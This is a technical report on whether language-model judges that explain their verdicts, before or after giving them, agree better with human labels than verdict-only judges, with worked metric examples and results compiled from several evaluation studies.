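# Whether AI judges that explain their verdicts are more reliable than judges that give only a verdict

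## What a judge outputs and how its reliability is measured

A language model acts as a judge when someone asks it to evaluate output, usually another language model's text. Researchers took up the practice because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which count the words a text shares with a reference text, miss much of what makes an open-ended answer good. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), distinguishes a judge's result, or verdict, from any explanation of that result and any feedback on how to improve the text. Many judges return only a verdict, while others also justify it in writing. One would naturally expect a judge that has to give reasons to judge better.

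Suppose a user asks how much a 15% tip on a $48 bill is. Answer A gives $7.20, while Answer B gives $7.80 and adds friendly advice about rounding up. One judge, told to reply with a letter only, returns "A". Another, told to justify its choice first, returns "15% of 48 is 7.20. Answer A has the right figure and Answer B does not. A". Both judges return the same verdict, but the longer reply also contains a claim that a reader can check.

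Judge prompts differ in whether they ask for an explanation. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a template for comparing two news summaries that ends "You do not need to explain the reason." A prompt printed in *TrustJudge* (2025) asks for a comparison and a short explanation, then a verdict given as a letter in square brackets.

In this report, "explanation" means the judge's explanation of its own verdict. The answers being judged often include explanations too, such as the worked steps of a maths solution. These may sway the judge for better or worse, but their effect is a separate question.

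### How a verdict comes about

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure picks one, and that token joins the input for the next step. Gu and colleagues write judging as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the material to be judged, C is a context that holds the instructions, ⊕ joins the two, P is the model's probability function, and E is the resulting evaluation.

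A judge that replies with a bare letter produces its verdict in a single step of this process. When an explanation comes first, the model computes the verdict token from an input that includes the whole explanation, which an explanation written after the verdict cannot be part of. The explanation may therefore settle the verdict before the judge writes it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that across 279 replies in which a reasoning field preceded the verdict field, the probability of the verdict word that the judge wrote never fell below 0.99998.

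In pairwise judging, the judge chooses between two answers, sometimes with a tie as a third option. In pointwise judging, it sees one answer alone and either scores it, for instance from 1 to 10, or rules it correct or incorrect. The two formats do not always give consistent results. Li and colleagues note that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, yet not prefer the first when it sees them side by side.

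Most uses of a judge need only its verdict. Benchmarks combine verdicts into win rates to rank models, and developers use verdicts as preference data or rewards when they train new models. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) points out that AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instruction-following, computes its headline win rate from the probabilities of a single output token. In these uses, an explanation is worth generating only if it makes the verdict better. An explanation can also help a person audit the judge, but then it must accurately describe how the judge reached its verdict. Audits of any sort seem to be rare. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model as judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

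### Accuracy, consistency, coherence and faithfulness

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a reference. In the tip example, the reference is arithmetic. For most open-ended tasks it is a human label, so accuracy means only agreement with the people who did the labelling. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. One annotator labelled each pair and a reviewer checked the label, so we don't know how often two annotators would have disagreed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges mark 600 answers to hard exam questions. For 553 of those answers, they used the majority vote of the judges under test as the reference, so the average accuracy they report, 96.5%, partly measures how well the judges agree with one another.

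A judge is consistent if its verdicts stay the same when it runs again on the same material, or when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the answers. Consistency is little evidence of accuracy. A judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdicts on every rerun, but if the better answer comes first in half the pairs, it is right half the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found a milder version of this in two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose verdicts barely changed between reruns although both had a marked preference for one position. Rerunning a judge and swapping the answers therefore test different things, and a report of "high consistency" is of little use unless it specifies which test was used.

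An explanation is coherent if it supports the verdict it accompanies. A judge that picks Answer B "because it is more helpful and also advises on rounding" is coherent but wrong about the tip. Explanations can also contradict the verdict. Villuri and colleagues found that, when replies began with a verdict, judges went on to reason and conclude in favour of the other answer on up to 5.5% of pairs.

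Mikhailov and colleagues report a case in which a judge gave a coherent explanation for a rejected verdict. Two answers listed the unique selling points of an online survey tool. The human annotator preferred the first for its richer detail. Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the second, explaining that the first confused general benefits of web-based software with features that set the product apart from competitors. The explanation fits the verdict, and many readers would find it reasonable, but when a single human label serves as the reference, that label alone determines whether the verdict counts as correct.

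Faithfulness is the most demanding of the four. An explanation is faithful if it names what caused the verdict. Suppose the judge in the tip example picks A and cites the arithmetic. An experimenter then swaps the two answers, and the judge picks the $7.80 answer because it now comes first, but cites its helpful tone. The original verdict was accurate and its explanation coherent, yet position decided both verdicts and neither explanation mentions it. A reader can assess coherence from the text alone, but assessing faithfulness requires an experimenter to change the suspected cause and see whether the verdict changes. Li and colleagues write that explanations let users understand a judge's decision-making process, but this is true only if the explanations are faithful, and fluent writing is not evidence of that.

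Researchers use "self-consistency" to mean different things. Mikhailov and colleagues use it for the match between a judge's explanation and its verdict, while Norman and colleagues use it for the match between a judge's repeated runs and its own majority verdict. A judge can score high on either of these measures and low on the other.

### Correcting for chance and for uneven labels

Raw accuracy overstates a judge's reliability when one label is much more common than the rest. For example, suppose a judge grades 100 solutions, of which 80 are labeled correct and 20 incorrect in the reference, and has the following record.

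| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: correct | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Reference: incorrect | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge's verdicts match the reference on 76 + 6 = 82 solutions, an accuracy of 82%. A program that printed "correct" every time would reach 80%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

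κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.82, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The reference label is "correct" in 80% of cases and the judge's verdict is "correct" in 90%, so by chance both would be "correct" in 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of cases and both "incorrect" in 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which makes pₑ = 0.74. Then κ = (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.31. The program that always prints "correct" has a κ of 0.

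Macro-F1 deals with the same problem by giving every label equal weight. For each label,

F1 = 2 × hits / (times the judge used the label + times the reference used it)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of these values. For "correct" the judge scores 2 × 76 / (90 + 80) ≈ 0.89, and for "incorrect" 2 × 6 / (10 + 20) = 0.40, so its macro-F1 is about 0.65. The constant program scores 0.89 and 0, and averages about 0.44. A gap of two points in accuracy has become a gap of twenty.

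In real data too, the choice of metric changes how judges compare with a simple baseline. In the data of Mikhailov and colleagues, annotators called 94.6% of the safety comparisons ties. A baseline that gives the most frequent human label reaches 66.0% accuracy over all criteria, and only one of the twelve judges, Gemini-2.5-Pro, beats it, with 68.8%. On macro-F1, nine judges beat the baseline, which scores 28.3 to Gemini-2.5-Pro's 49.4.

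When one label dominates, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements push κ close to zero, even if the two raters agree on nearly everything. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason and reports raw agreement with two alternative coefficients. Comparisons between raw agreement and κ also need care. Norman and colleagues report that raw agreement exceeds κ by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences; their best judge has an agreement of 0.849 and a κ of 0.511. Chance correction can hardly explain the whole gap. If the three labels (A, B and tie) are about equally common, as the paper describes them, pₑ is near one third and an agreement of 0.849 would give a κ of about 0.77. But the agreement figure leaves out the pairs that humans called ties, and κ probably includes them, so part of the gap reflects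 how badly judges handle ties.

A single score does not show whether a judge tends to pass wrong answers or fail right ones, so Vaugrante and Hagendorff also report leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it passes a wrong answer. On items where almost all judges agreed, leniency ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for another, although their accuracy was similar. They also report a switch rate, the share of items whose verdict changes when one design choice changes, because two setups can be equally accurate and still disagree about which answers are right.

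### Why a fair comparison is difficult

To measure the effect of explanations, one would run the same judge twice on the same items and change only whether it explains its verdicts. In practice, several other things tend to change too.

The first complication is that reasoning models generate private reasoning before their visible reply, whether or not anyone asked for an explanation, and users may see only part of it or none. A model that returns only "A" may have worked through the problem at length. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten judges, all reasoning models, that returned only a verdict in a fixed format. The judges were no less accurate at the low effort setting than at medium. Because the experiment varied only the amount of private reasoning, it does not show how a judge performs with none, or what a requested explanation would have added. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*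 (2025) likewise compares models that think before the verdict with models that do not, so its title can mislead readers looking for evidence on written justifications. Even the well-matched experiment of Mikhailov and colleagues includes two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, which probably reasoned privately even when they gave no explanation.

Turning the thinking mode off does not guarantee a bare verdict either. Villuri and colleagues turned it off for three small Qwen3 models and told them to answer with exactly one character. On JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs, mostly on technical questions, the models would have begun with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. With the same prompt, the 8B model complied every time on LLMBar, whose items are short instruction-following comparisons. Evaluation software can still force a letter by comparing only the probabilities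 of the permitted answers. Forcing a letter changed accuracy by less than a point in seven of ten conditions, but it made the judges seem far more sensitive to the order of the answers than they were.

Studies also differ in how much of the prompt they change to compare judges with and without explanations. Mikhailov and colleagues kept the task wording fixed and replaced an instruction to output only the verdict with a request for one or two sentences of reasoning first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also changed the instruction, from asking for a detailed explanation before the verdict to asking for a verdict with no rationale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompt adds detailed rules and further examples as well as a step-by-step reasoning procedure. Leniency fell from 81.3% with their shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, but it is unclear how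 much of the drop the reasoning procedure caused.

Sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less probable token, may also differ between the two conditions. In *SLMJury* (2026), judges without a thinking mode run at temperature 0 and thinking judges at 0.6. This difference alone could make a thinking judge look less consistent. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

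Sometimes a program can't extract a verdict from a judge's reply. Mikhailov and colleagues count these replies as errors, as many benchmarks do, and asking for an explanation changes how often they occur. When judges rated all five criteria in one call, explanations raised macro-F1 by 1.4 points on average. The three judges with the most unreadable replies gained 7.0 points, while their share of readable verdicts rose by 10.9 percentage points. Six of the other nine judges got worse. Among the seven judges that nearly always produced a readable verdict, the average effect was zero. But formatting doesn't explain the whole gain. When only readable verdicts are counted, the average gain in accuracy shrinks only from 2.4 to 2.1 points, so the weaker judges may also have judged somewhat better.

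Comparing two judges only on the items where both gave a readable verdict keeps unreadable replies from being counted as verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) does this in its significance tests. In the paper's debate experiment, the software recorded "A" whenever it could not read a first-round reply and did not count how often this happened, so the authors do not attribute the large shifts they observed to debate.

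Last, a judge that explains its verdict uses more computation than one that doesn't. *SLMJury* allows 10 tokens for a quick verdict and 8,192 for a reasoned one. It excludes models that always reason before answering, because they use up the 10 tokens before they reach a verdict. A stricter test would give the verdict-only judge the same token budget, for example to take repeated votes. Repeated votes seem to help little, though, because a judge tends to repeat its own mistakes. When Yang and colleagues took a majority over five samples from their smallest judge, accuracy on LLMBar rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

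## Explanations written before the verdict and after it

A judge can be prompted to give a verdict alone, an explanation followed by a verdict, or a verdict followed by an explanation. Only an explanation that comes before the verdict can influence it. But an influential early experiment found that judges did better even when they explained their verdicts afterwards.

### The three procedures as formulas

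Let x stand for everything the judge reads, including its instructions, v for a verdict and e for an explanation. A verdict-only judge draws its verdict from a single distribution:

p(v | x)

An explain-first judge draws an explanation from p(e | x) and then a verdict from p(v | x, e). Its overall chance of reaching v is a sum over all the explanations it might have written:

Σₑ p(e | x) p(v | x, e)

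Suppose that, in the earlier question about the 15% tip, the judge calculates the tip in 70% of runs and then picks the correct answer, $7.20, 98% of the time. In the other 30% of runs it discusses tone and then picks that answer only 30% of the time. Its overall chance of a correct verdict is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.78. But each run contains only one explanation, so the user gets either a verdict that is almost certainly correct or one that is probably wrong.

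The sum need not equal p(v | x). The law of total probability doesn't guarantee equality here because p(v | x) is measured when the verdict is the first token of the reply, while the sum uses verdicts that follow a paragraph of text. A model's immediate answer can differ from the average of the answers it would give after writing that text.

For a verdict-first judge, the probability of a verdict together with an explanation is

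p(v | x) p(e | x, v)

For any verdict, the probabilities of the explanations that could follow it add up to 1, so summing over e leaves p(v | x). Software could cut the reply off after the verdict and lose only the explanation. But the prompt x differs between the two judges, since one prompt asks for an explanation and the other forbids it, and the model reads the prompt before it writes the verdict. If a verdict-first judge outperforms a verdict-only judge, the cause must be the wording of the prompt.

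*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) argued early on against templates that put the conclusion first, because an explanation written afterward cannot support it. The paper's template puts the explanation first, and the paper samples several scores with the answers in both positions. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) enforces this order in two steps. The judge first writes up to 256 tokens of reasoning about whether an answer is correct. The software then adds this text to the conversation and asks for a single Yes or No.

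Reasoning models complicate all three formulas, since even a verdict-first reply follows private reasoning that may have influenced the verdict.

### Chiang and Lee's experiment

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, compared the procedures on one judge, the ChatGPT model gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. The model rated 1,600 news summaries from the SummEval dataset and 360 conversational replies from the Topical-Chat dataset. For each item and attribute, such as fluency, they sampled 20 ratings at temperature 1 and averaged them. They then compared these averages with human ratings using Pearson's r, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

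The "score only" prompt asked for only a number. "Rate-explain" asked for a rating and then a rationale, and "analyze-rate" asked for a concise analysis and then a rating. A fourth prompt, "free text", asked how good the text was on a given scale and did not specify the form of the reply.

| Attribute | Score only | Free text | Rate-explain | Analyze-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval: coherence | 0.344 | 0.460 | 0.557 | 0.635 |
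| SummEval: consistency | 0.328 | 0.476 | 0.473 | 0.537 |
| SummEval: fluency | 0.361 | 0.477 | 0.451 | 0.479 |
| SummEval: relevance | 0.353 | 0.324 | 0.509 | 0.444 |
| Topical-Chat: naturalness | 0.408 | 0.464 | 0.524 | 0.573 |
| Topical-Chat: coherence | 0.443 | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.486 |
| Topical-Chat: engagingness | 0.557 | 0.611 | 0.567 | 0.628 |
| Topical-Chat: groundedness | 0.358 | 0.563 | 0.580 | 0.725 |

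Asking for an explanation, either before or after the score, beat asking for a score alone on every attribute, although a few of the gaps are tiny. Chiang and Lee advised researchers always to ask ChatGPT to explain or analyse when rating. They did not find either order significantly better, and suggested averaging the ratings from both.

Analyze-rate has the higher correlation on seven of the eight attributes, which suggests an advantage for explaining first, but the Topical-Chat half of that evidence is uncertain. The paper also computes these correlations dialogue by dialogue, and every row changes except analyze-rate, whose four values are identical in both tables. One table probably contains a copying error. If the analyze-rate values belong to the dialogue-by-dialogue method, each order has the higher correlation on two of the four Topical-Chat attributes.

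### Why a later explanation might seem to help

Chiang and Lee guessed that a model asked for an explanation tends to give ratings that are easier to explain, and that ratings close to human ones are easier to explain. The request could have this effect because it is in the prompt, but they did not test their guess.

Their own free-text results suggest that much of the gain came from dropping the "scores only" instruction. When the prompt left the form of the reply open, ChatGPT still mostly returned a bare number, yet its correlation with human ratings rose on seven of the eight attributes. Averaged over all eight, r is 0.39 for score only, 0.49 for free text and 0.52 for rate-explain, so free text achieved about three quarters of rate-explain's gain with almost no explanations. The free-text prompts also restate each criterion as a question, which may account for some of the difference,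 but the comparison does suggest that the score-only prompt was a poor baseline.

Averaging may also explain part of the difference. If 20 ratings are identical, their mean is a whole number, but if they vary, their mean can separate two summaries that both deserve roughly a 4. If the score-only prompt produced less varied ratings, its averages would be coarser and its correlations lower, even if its most likely rating was as good. The temperature tests fit this explanation. As the temperature fell from 1 to 0.3, the score-only judge's correlation on coherence dropped from 0.450 to 0.356, while rate-explain's dropped only from 0.557 to 0.548. The score-only prompt in these tests also included evaluation steps written by the model, and the runs at 0.3 averaged five ratings instead of 20. Lower temperatures make ratings more alike, which would lower the score-only judge's correlation more if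 its ratings already varied less. Confirming this would require comparing the spread of individual ratings under each prompt.

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, came closer to isolating the request. They asked GPT models to rate 25 sets of flawed dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems) and to reply in JSON, a structured text format. The prompts differed only in whether the reply had a field for reasons and in where that field stood. These are the mean scores for three of the models:

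| Judge | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

Asking GPT-4-0613 for reasons after the score made almost no difference, while asking for them before the score raised the mean by about two points. GPT-4-1106 showed the opposite pattern, since asking for reasons affected its scores but the order hardly did. When the prompt showed a sample reply instead of describing the format, asking GPT-4-1106 for reasons after the score lowered its mean from 8.18 to 7.55. The wording may explain the reversal, since only the described format told the judge to "point out the issues", which could well make it harsher.

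These results confirm that asking a judge to explain its verdict after giving it can change the verdict, in either direction. They cannot show whether the change is an improvement, because Chen and colleagues collected no human ratings. The effect of order also depended on the rest of the prompt. The differences between formats shrank when the researchers repeated the test on one set of dialogues without their special rules, such as one that gave the number of issues priority over their impact.

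### Later evidence on order

*Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (Jia, Komma and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a judge's ratings were closer to human ratings when its analysis came before the rating or after it. The judge was Falcon-7b-instruct, a small open model, and it rated customer dialogues from Amazon. Spearman's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.23 with the analysis first and 0.10 with the rating first. With the rating first, the judge called almost every dialogue defective. Its accuracy was 59%, the same as labelling every dialogue defective, compared with 67% when the analysis came first.

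The result favours explaining first, but the analysis-first prompt also listed four aspects to examine, including the user's goal and feedback, while the rating-first prompt did not. That extra guidance may explain some of the gain, and results from a judge this weak are a poor guide to how stronger judges behave. Jia and colleagues also noticed that rating-first scores did not always match the reasons that followed. This would be expected if the model gives a score with little analysis and then describes the dialogue more carefully.

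Some papers present the case for explaining first as more settled than it is. *BatchEval* (2024) cites Chiang and Lee for the view that analysing before scoring typically performs better, a stronger claim than they made. Li and colleagues write that providing an explanation leads to more accurate verdicts, but do not distinguish explanations written before the verdict from those written after it. *HPSS* (2025), a method that searches for good judge prompts, instead treats "no explanation", "explanation first" and "rating first" as options to try on each task.

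More recent experiments, such as the one in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tend to compare judges that explain before the verdict with judges that give only a verdict, and omit judges that explain afterward. This helps in choosing a prompt, but if the judge that explains first does better, the comparison can't show whether the improvement came from writing the explanation or from being asked for one. Most direct comparisons of order used models without private reasoning, so their results may not apply to current judges.

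### When the verdict token records an earlier choice

When a judge explains before giving its verdict, the verdict is often already settled by the time the judge writes it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, judges read a claim with evidence about it and return one of four verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting, or is insufficient. The paper examines why judges often choose "supports" or "refutes" when the dataset's label is "conflicting". If the verdict were still unsettled at the verdict token, "conflicting" might have a fair share of the probability there.

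The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote its reasoning first, and its verdict was almost certain by the time it reached the verdict field. In all 57 cases where the judge wrongly chose a side, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens. According to the paper, the verdict token records a decision the model has already made in its written reasoning. In the formula, p(v | x, e) is close to 1 for a single verdict, and the uncertainty lies in p(e | x), that is, in which explanation the model writes.

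The same model also ran on a second provider's servers, with the same prompt and the most probable token chosen at each step. The two sets of verdicts differed on 22% of the claims. Even when the verdict token has a probability of nearly 1, the verdict can therefore change on another run, at least when the serving software changes.

These measurements show that the choice was settled before the verdict token, but not that the explanation settled it. The model may have favored the same verdict just as strongly before it wrote anything, and the explanation may have followed from that preference. Distinguishing these possibilities would require measuring which verdict the model favors before the explanation begins, or replacing the explanation with another and checking whether the verdict changes to match.

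Another experiment in *Cherry-pick Override* varies what the judge reads before its verdict. Four judges first listed the evidence for and against each claim, then received their own list together with the usual prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of wrongly choosing a side fell from 29.3% to 18.0%, but its false "conflicting" verdicts on one-sided evidence rose from 9% to 20%. Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b improved by eight to nine percentage points, while Mistral Small 4 showed no clear change. Only gpt-oss-120b improved without a measurable rise in false "conflicting" verdicts.

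Judges often ruled against evidence they had listed before the verdict. In 18 of the 27 cases where GPT-5.6 Terra still chose a side, its own list contained evidence for the other side. The same was true of Claude Sonnet 5 in 23 of 33 cases. A model can therefore write relevant, correct text before its verdict without that text changing the outcome. The error rates depend on uncertain labels. When two reviewers relabelled 20 of the claims, there was no claim that both labelled as a case where the conflict should stand.

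### Reading a verdict the judge has not written

When evaluation software makes a verdict-only judge answer with a letter, the judge might otherwise have written something else. Suppose its first token would be "A" with probability 0.003, "B" with probability 0.001, and otherwise the start of a sentence such as "To compare these answers". The software records A as the verdict, based on a difference of 0.002 between two very unlikely tokens.

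Villuri and colleagues measured how this affects position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its position. They showed small open judges each pair in both orders and counted how often the preferred answer changed. They compared the forced reading with a generated one, in which the judge could write up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 on a second attempt, before software extracted its verdict. The readings differed on pairs where the judge would not have begun with a label in both orders. On 924 such pairs, the forced verdict flipped 89.7% of the time and the generated verdict 47.5%.

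With two labels and no ties, a flip means the judge chose the same position both times. In 827 of the 829 forced flips, that position was the first. The forced reading reflected little except which answer the judge saw first.

Such a large distortion can leave accuracy almost unchanged, because a judge that always picks the first answer is right in one of the two orders and so scores 50%. The generated verdicts were also close to chance on these hard pairs. Forcing a letter rarely moved accuracy by more than a point, partly because in five of the ten conditions the judge almost always began with a label, so the two readings could hardly differ. In the other five, accuracy probably moved by more than a point in three, and in one condition it moved by 6.7 points.

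Villuri and colleagues treat the inflated flip rate as a measurement error, which is correct if the audit is meant to measure what the judge would have written. But some systems use constrained decoding, which blocks every token except the permitted labels. Users of those systems receive the forced letter as the verdict, so its position bias is real. The generated verdicts come from judges that started reasoning although the prompt had asked for one character. The 42-point gap therefore compares a forced verdict with a verdict reached after an unrequested explanation. The uncommitted pairs all come from Qwen3 models of at most 8 billion parameters, so larger judges may behave differently.

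### Testing a verdict-only judge

A study may exaggerate how much explanations reduce position bias if it forces the verdict-only judge to answer with a letter but lets the explain-first judge write freely. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often the judge would have begun with a label without being forced, which takes one pass of the model per pair and no human annotations. The rate does not carry over from one prompt to another. For Qwen3-8B on JudgeBench, it rose from 50.6% to 67.6% when the labels changed from X and Y to 1 and 2.

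Generating a short reply and parsing it avoids the forced letter, but the recorded verdict then depends on the parser. The parser in *SLMJury* tries several patterns in turn and, as a last resort, takes the final occurrence of "correct" or "incorrect" as the verdict. If a judge limited to ten tokens began "To check whether the solution is correct", the parser would apparently record the solution as correct before the judge had checked it. The parser also uses the last match, so if a verdict-first judge gives one verdict and then argues its way to the other, the parser may record the second. In that case the explanation affects the recorded verdict, although it could not affect the first one.

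A model's internal state may also contain information that its verdict doesn't reflect. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on 50 judges. On LLMBar, accuracy was 48.3% for the raw verdicts and 84.6% for the best type of probe, while on JudgeBench it rose only from 51.6% to 54.8%. A probe learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy doesn't show how well the judge would do with a better prompt. But a poor verdict-only score on LLMBar is weak evidence that the model needs to write an explanation to tell the answers apart.

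Judging by the formulas, a better control would be to ask the judge for a verdict and then an explanation, but stop the reply once the verdict is complete. This uses about as much compute as a verdict-only judge. Comparing the control with a verdict-only judge measures the effect of asking for an explanation. Comparing it with an explain-first judge whose prompt is otherwise identical measures the effect of writing the explanation before the verdict.

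## Accuracy when the answer can be checked

When a question has a checkable answer, explaining can change a judge's accuracy in two ways. It can repair a verdict that would have been wrong, or break one that would have been right. Let a be the judge's accuracy without an explanation, r the share of its wrong verdicts that explaining repairs, and b the share of its right verdicts that explaining breaks. Then

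change in accuracy = r(1 − a) − b·a

Suppose that a judge that explains its verdicts corrects 30% of those it would otherwise get wrong, but gets wrong 5% of those it would otherwise get right. A judge that starts at 80% accuracy gains 0.3 × 20 = 6 points and loses 0.05 × 80 = 4, a net gain of 2 points. A judge that starts at 90% gains 3 points and loses 4.5, a net loss of 1.5. The break-even accuracy is r/(r + b), where r is the share of wrong verdicts corrected and b is the share of right verdicts made wrong. Here it is about 86%. Explanations of the same quality can therefore help a weak judge and harm a strong one, because the strong judge has few errors to correct and many right verdicts to get wrong.

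Both r and b vary with the judge and the task, and researchers can measure them only by comparing verdicts item by item. Most papers report total accuracy, which doesn't show how many verdicts changed. A judge whose accuracy stays at 90% may have changed no verdicts, or it may have repaired 50 and broken 50 others.

### Judging without a reference answer

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports the largest gains. It tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in four categories (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning). The Reasoning category consists of mathematics and code, so its labels are the easiest to check. Each model judged every pair in both orders, with thinking mode off and with it on. The prompt was the same in both modes, so only the private reasoning varied.

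Thinking raised average accuracy by about 10 points at every model size. The paper also gave the non-thinking judges other kinds of help: worked examples, a rubric (a list of criteria for each category), a reference answer written by Claude Sonnet 3.5, and several runs combined into one verdict. These are the results for the 4B model, with computation relative to the plain prompt:

| Setup | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean | Computation |
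|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0× |
| Seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2× |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3× |
| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4× |
| Combined runs | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0× |
| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8× |

In the Reasoning category, thinking cut the judge's error rate from 22.9% to 3.9%, so it must have corrected at least 83% of the wrong verdicts. In the Chat category, where the judge was already right 95% of the time, thinking raised accuracy by one percentage point.

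The paper mainly compares thinking with giving the judge seven examples, the alternative that uses the most computation. The examples gain less than half as much as thinking and use more than four times the computation. A rubric gains slightly more than the examples at 1.3 times the baseline computation, and on Safety it beats thinking by almost eight points. The paper's explanation is that whether a refusal is appropriate depends on a policy, which the rubric states. A judge can't deduce rules that someone else has chosen. The main results list thinking mode only once for each model, so they don't show whether thinking with a rubric would do better than either alone.

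A small enough model gains little from thinking or from a rubric. On Chat Hard and Safety, the 0.6B judge scored below 50% with or without thinking. According to the paper, rubrics consistently helped on Safety across model sizes, but the rubric lowered the 0.6B model's accuracy from 47.8% to 44.0%. Thinking also helped in languages other than English, raising average accuracy on a multilingual version of the benchmark from 75.6% to 84.5%.

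### Judging with a reference answer

*SLMJury* seems to contradict these results. The paper tested 13 small judges that could give both a quick verdict of at most 10 tokens and a reasoned one of up to 8,192. The judges ruled on solutions to problems from eight datasets, and each gave 64,824 verdicts per setting. Two models wrote the solutions, and one of them, LLaMA-3.1-8B, was also a judge. Quick verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 judges in mathematics, but reasoned verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 on general tasks, which test common sense, pronoun resolution and resistance to common misconceptions.

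Phi-4, the most accurate judge with quick verdicts, fell from 89.55% to 87.17% when it reasoned. Qwen3-4B rose from 71.43% to 94.55% on WinoGrande, a dataset in which the solver has to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Averaging the three mathematics datasets and the three general ones gives the following accuracies for six of the judges:

| Judge | Maths, quick | Maths, reasoned | General, quick | General, reasoned |
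|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.6 | 86.7 | 62.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.3 | 91.9 | 80.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.6 | 94.1 | 74.8 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.9 | 94.4 | 58.7 | 80.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 92.0 | 83.4 | 75.5 |
| Phi-4 | 95.9 | 93.3 | 86.5 | 85.8 |

The paper concludes that the type of task decides whether reasoning helps, since the same judge can gain accuracy on one type and lose it on another. Starting accuracy also explains much of the pattern. In mathematics, all five judges that gained from reasoning started below 90%, and all eight that lost started above 94%. On general tasks, all six judges that started below 75% gained, while only two of the seven that started above 79% did. Qwen2.5-7B loses in mathematics and gains on general tasks, but it also makes about ten times as many errors on general tasks, so there are far more for reasoning to correct. Starting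 accuracy doesn't fully explain the results, because the level at which reasoning stops helping differs between judges. Qwen3-1.7B gains in mathematics from 89.3%, while LLaMA-3.1-8B loses eight points on general tasks from 83.4%.

The quick judges already score so high in mathematics because every judge sees the reference answer, with a worked solution where the dataset has one. Checking whether a solution ends in the same number as the reference takes very little reasoning. But the Qwen3 judges on RewardBench had to decide which of two answers was right without a reference answer.

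The two papers share three models, and their results differ for only one, Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B gained from reasoning on mathematical material in both. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B reached similar accuracy in both, 94.1% in *SLMJury* and 96.1% in RewardBench's Reasoning category. Without reasoning, it scored 96.6% in *SLMJury*, where it could see the reference answer, but 77.1% in RewardBench, where it could not. The reference seems to supply most of what the judge would otherwise have to compute. The RewardBench experiment partly supports this, since adding a reference answer without reasoning raised the 4B judge's accuracy from 77.1% to 85.7%. That is still below 96.6%, perhaps because Sonnet 3.5 wrote those references and some may be wrong.

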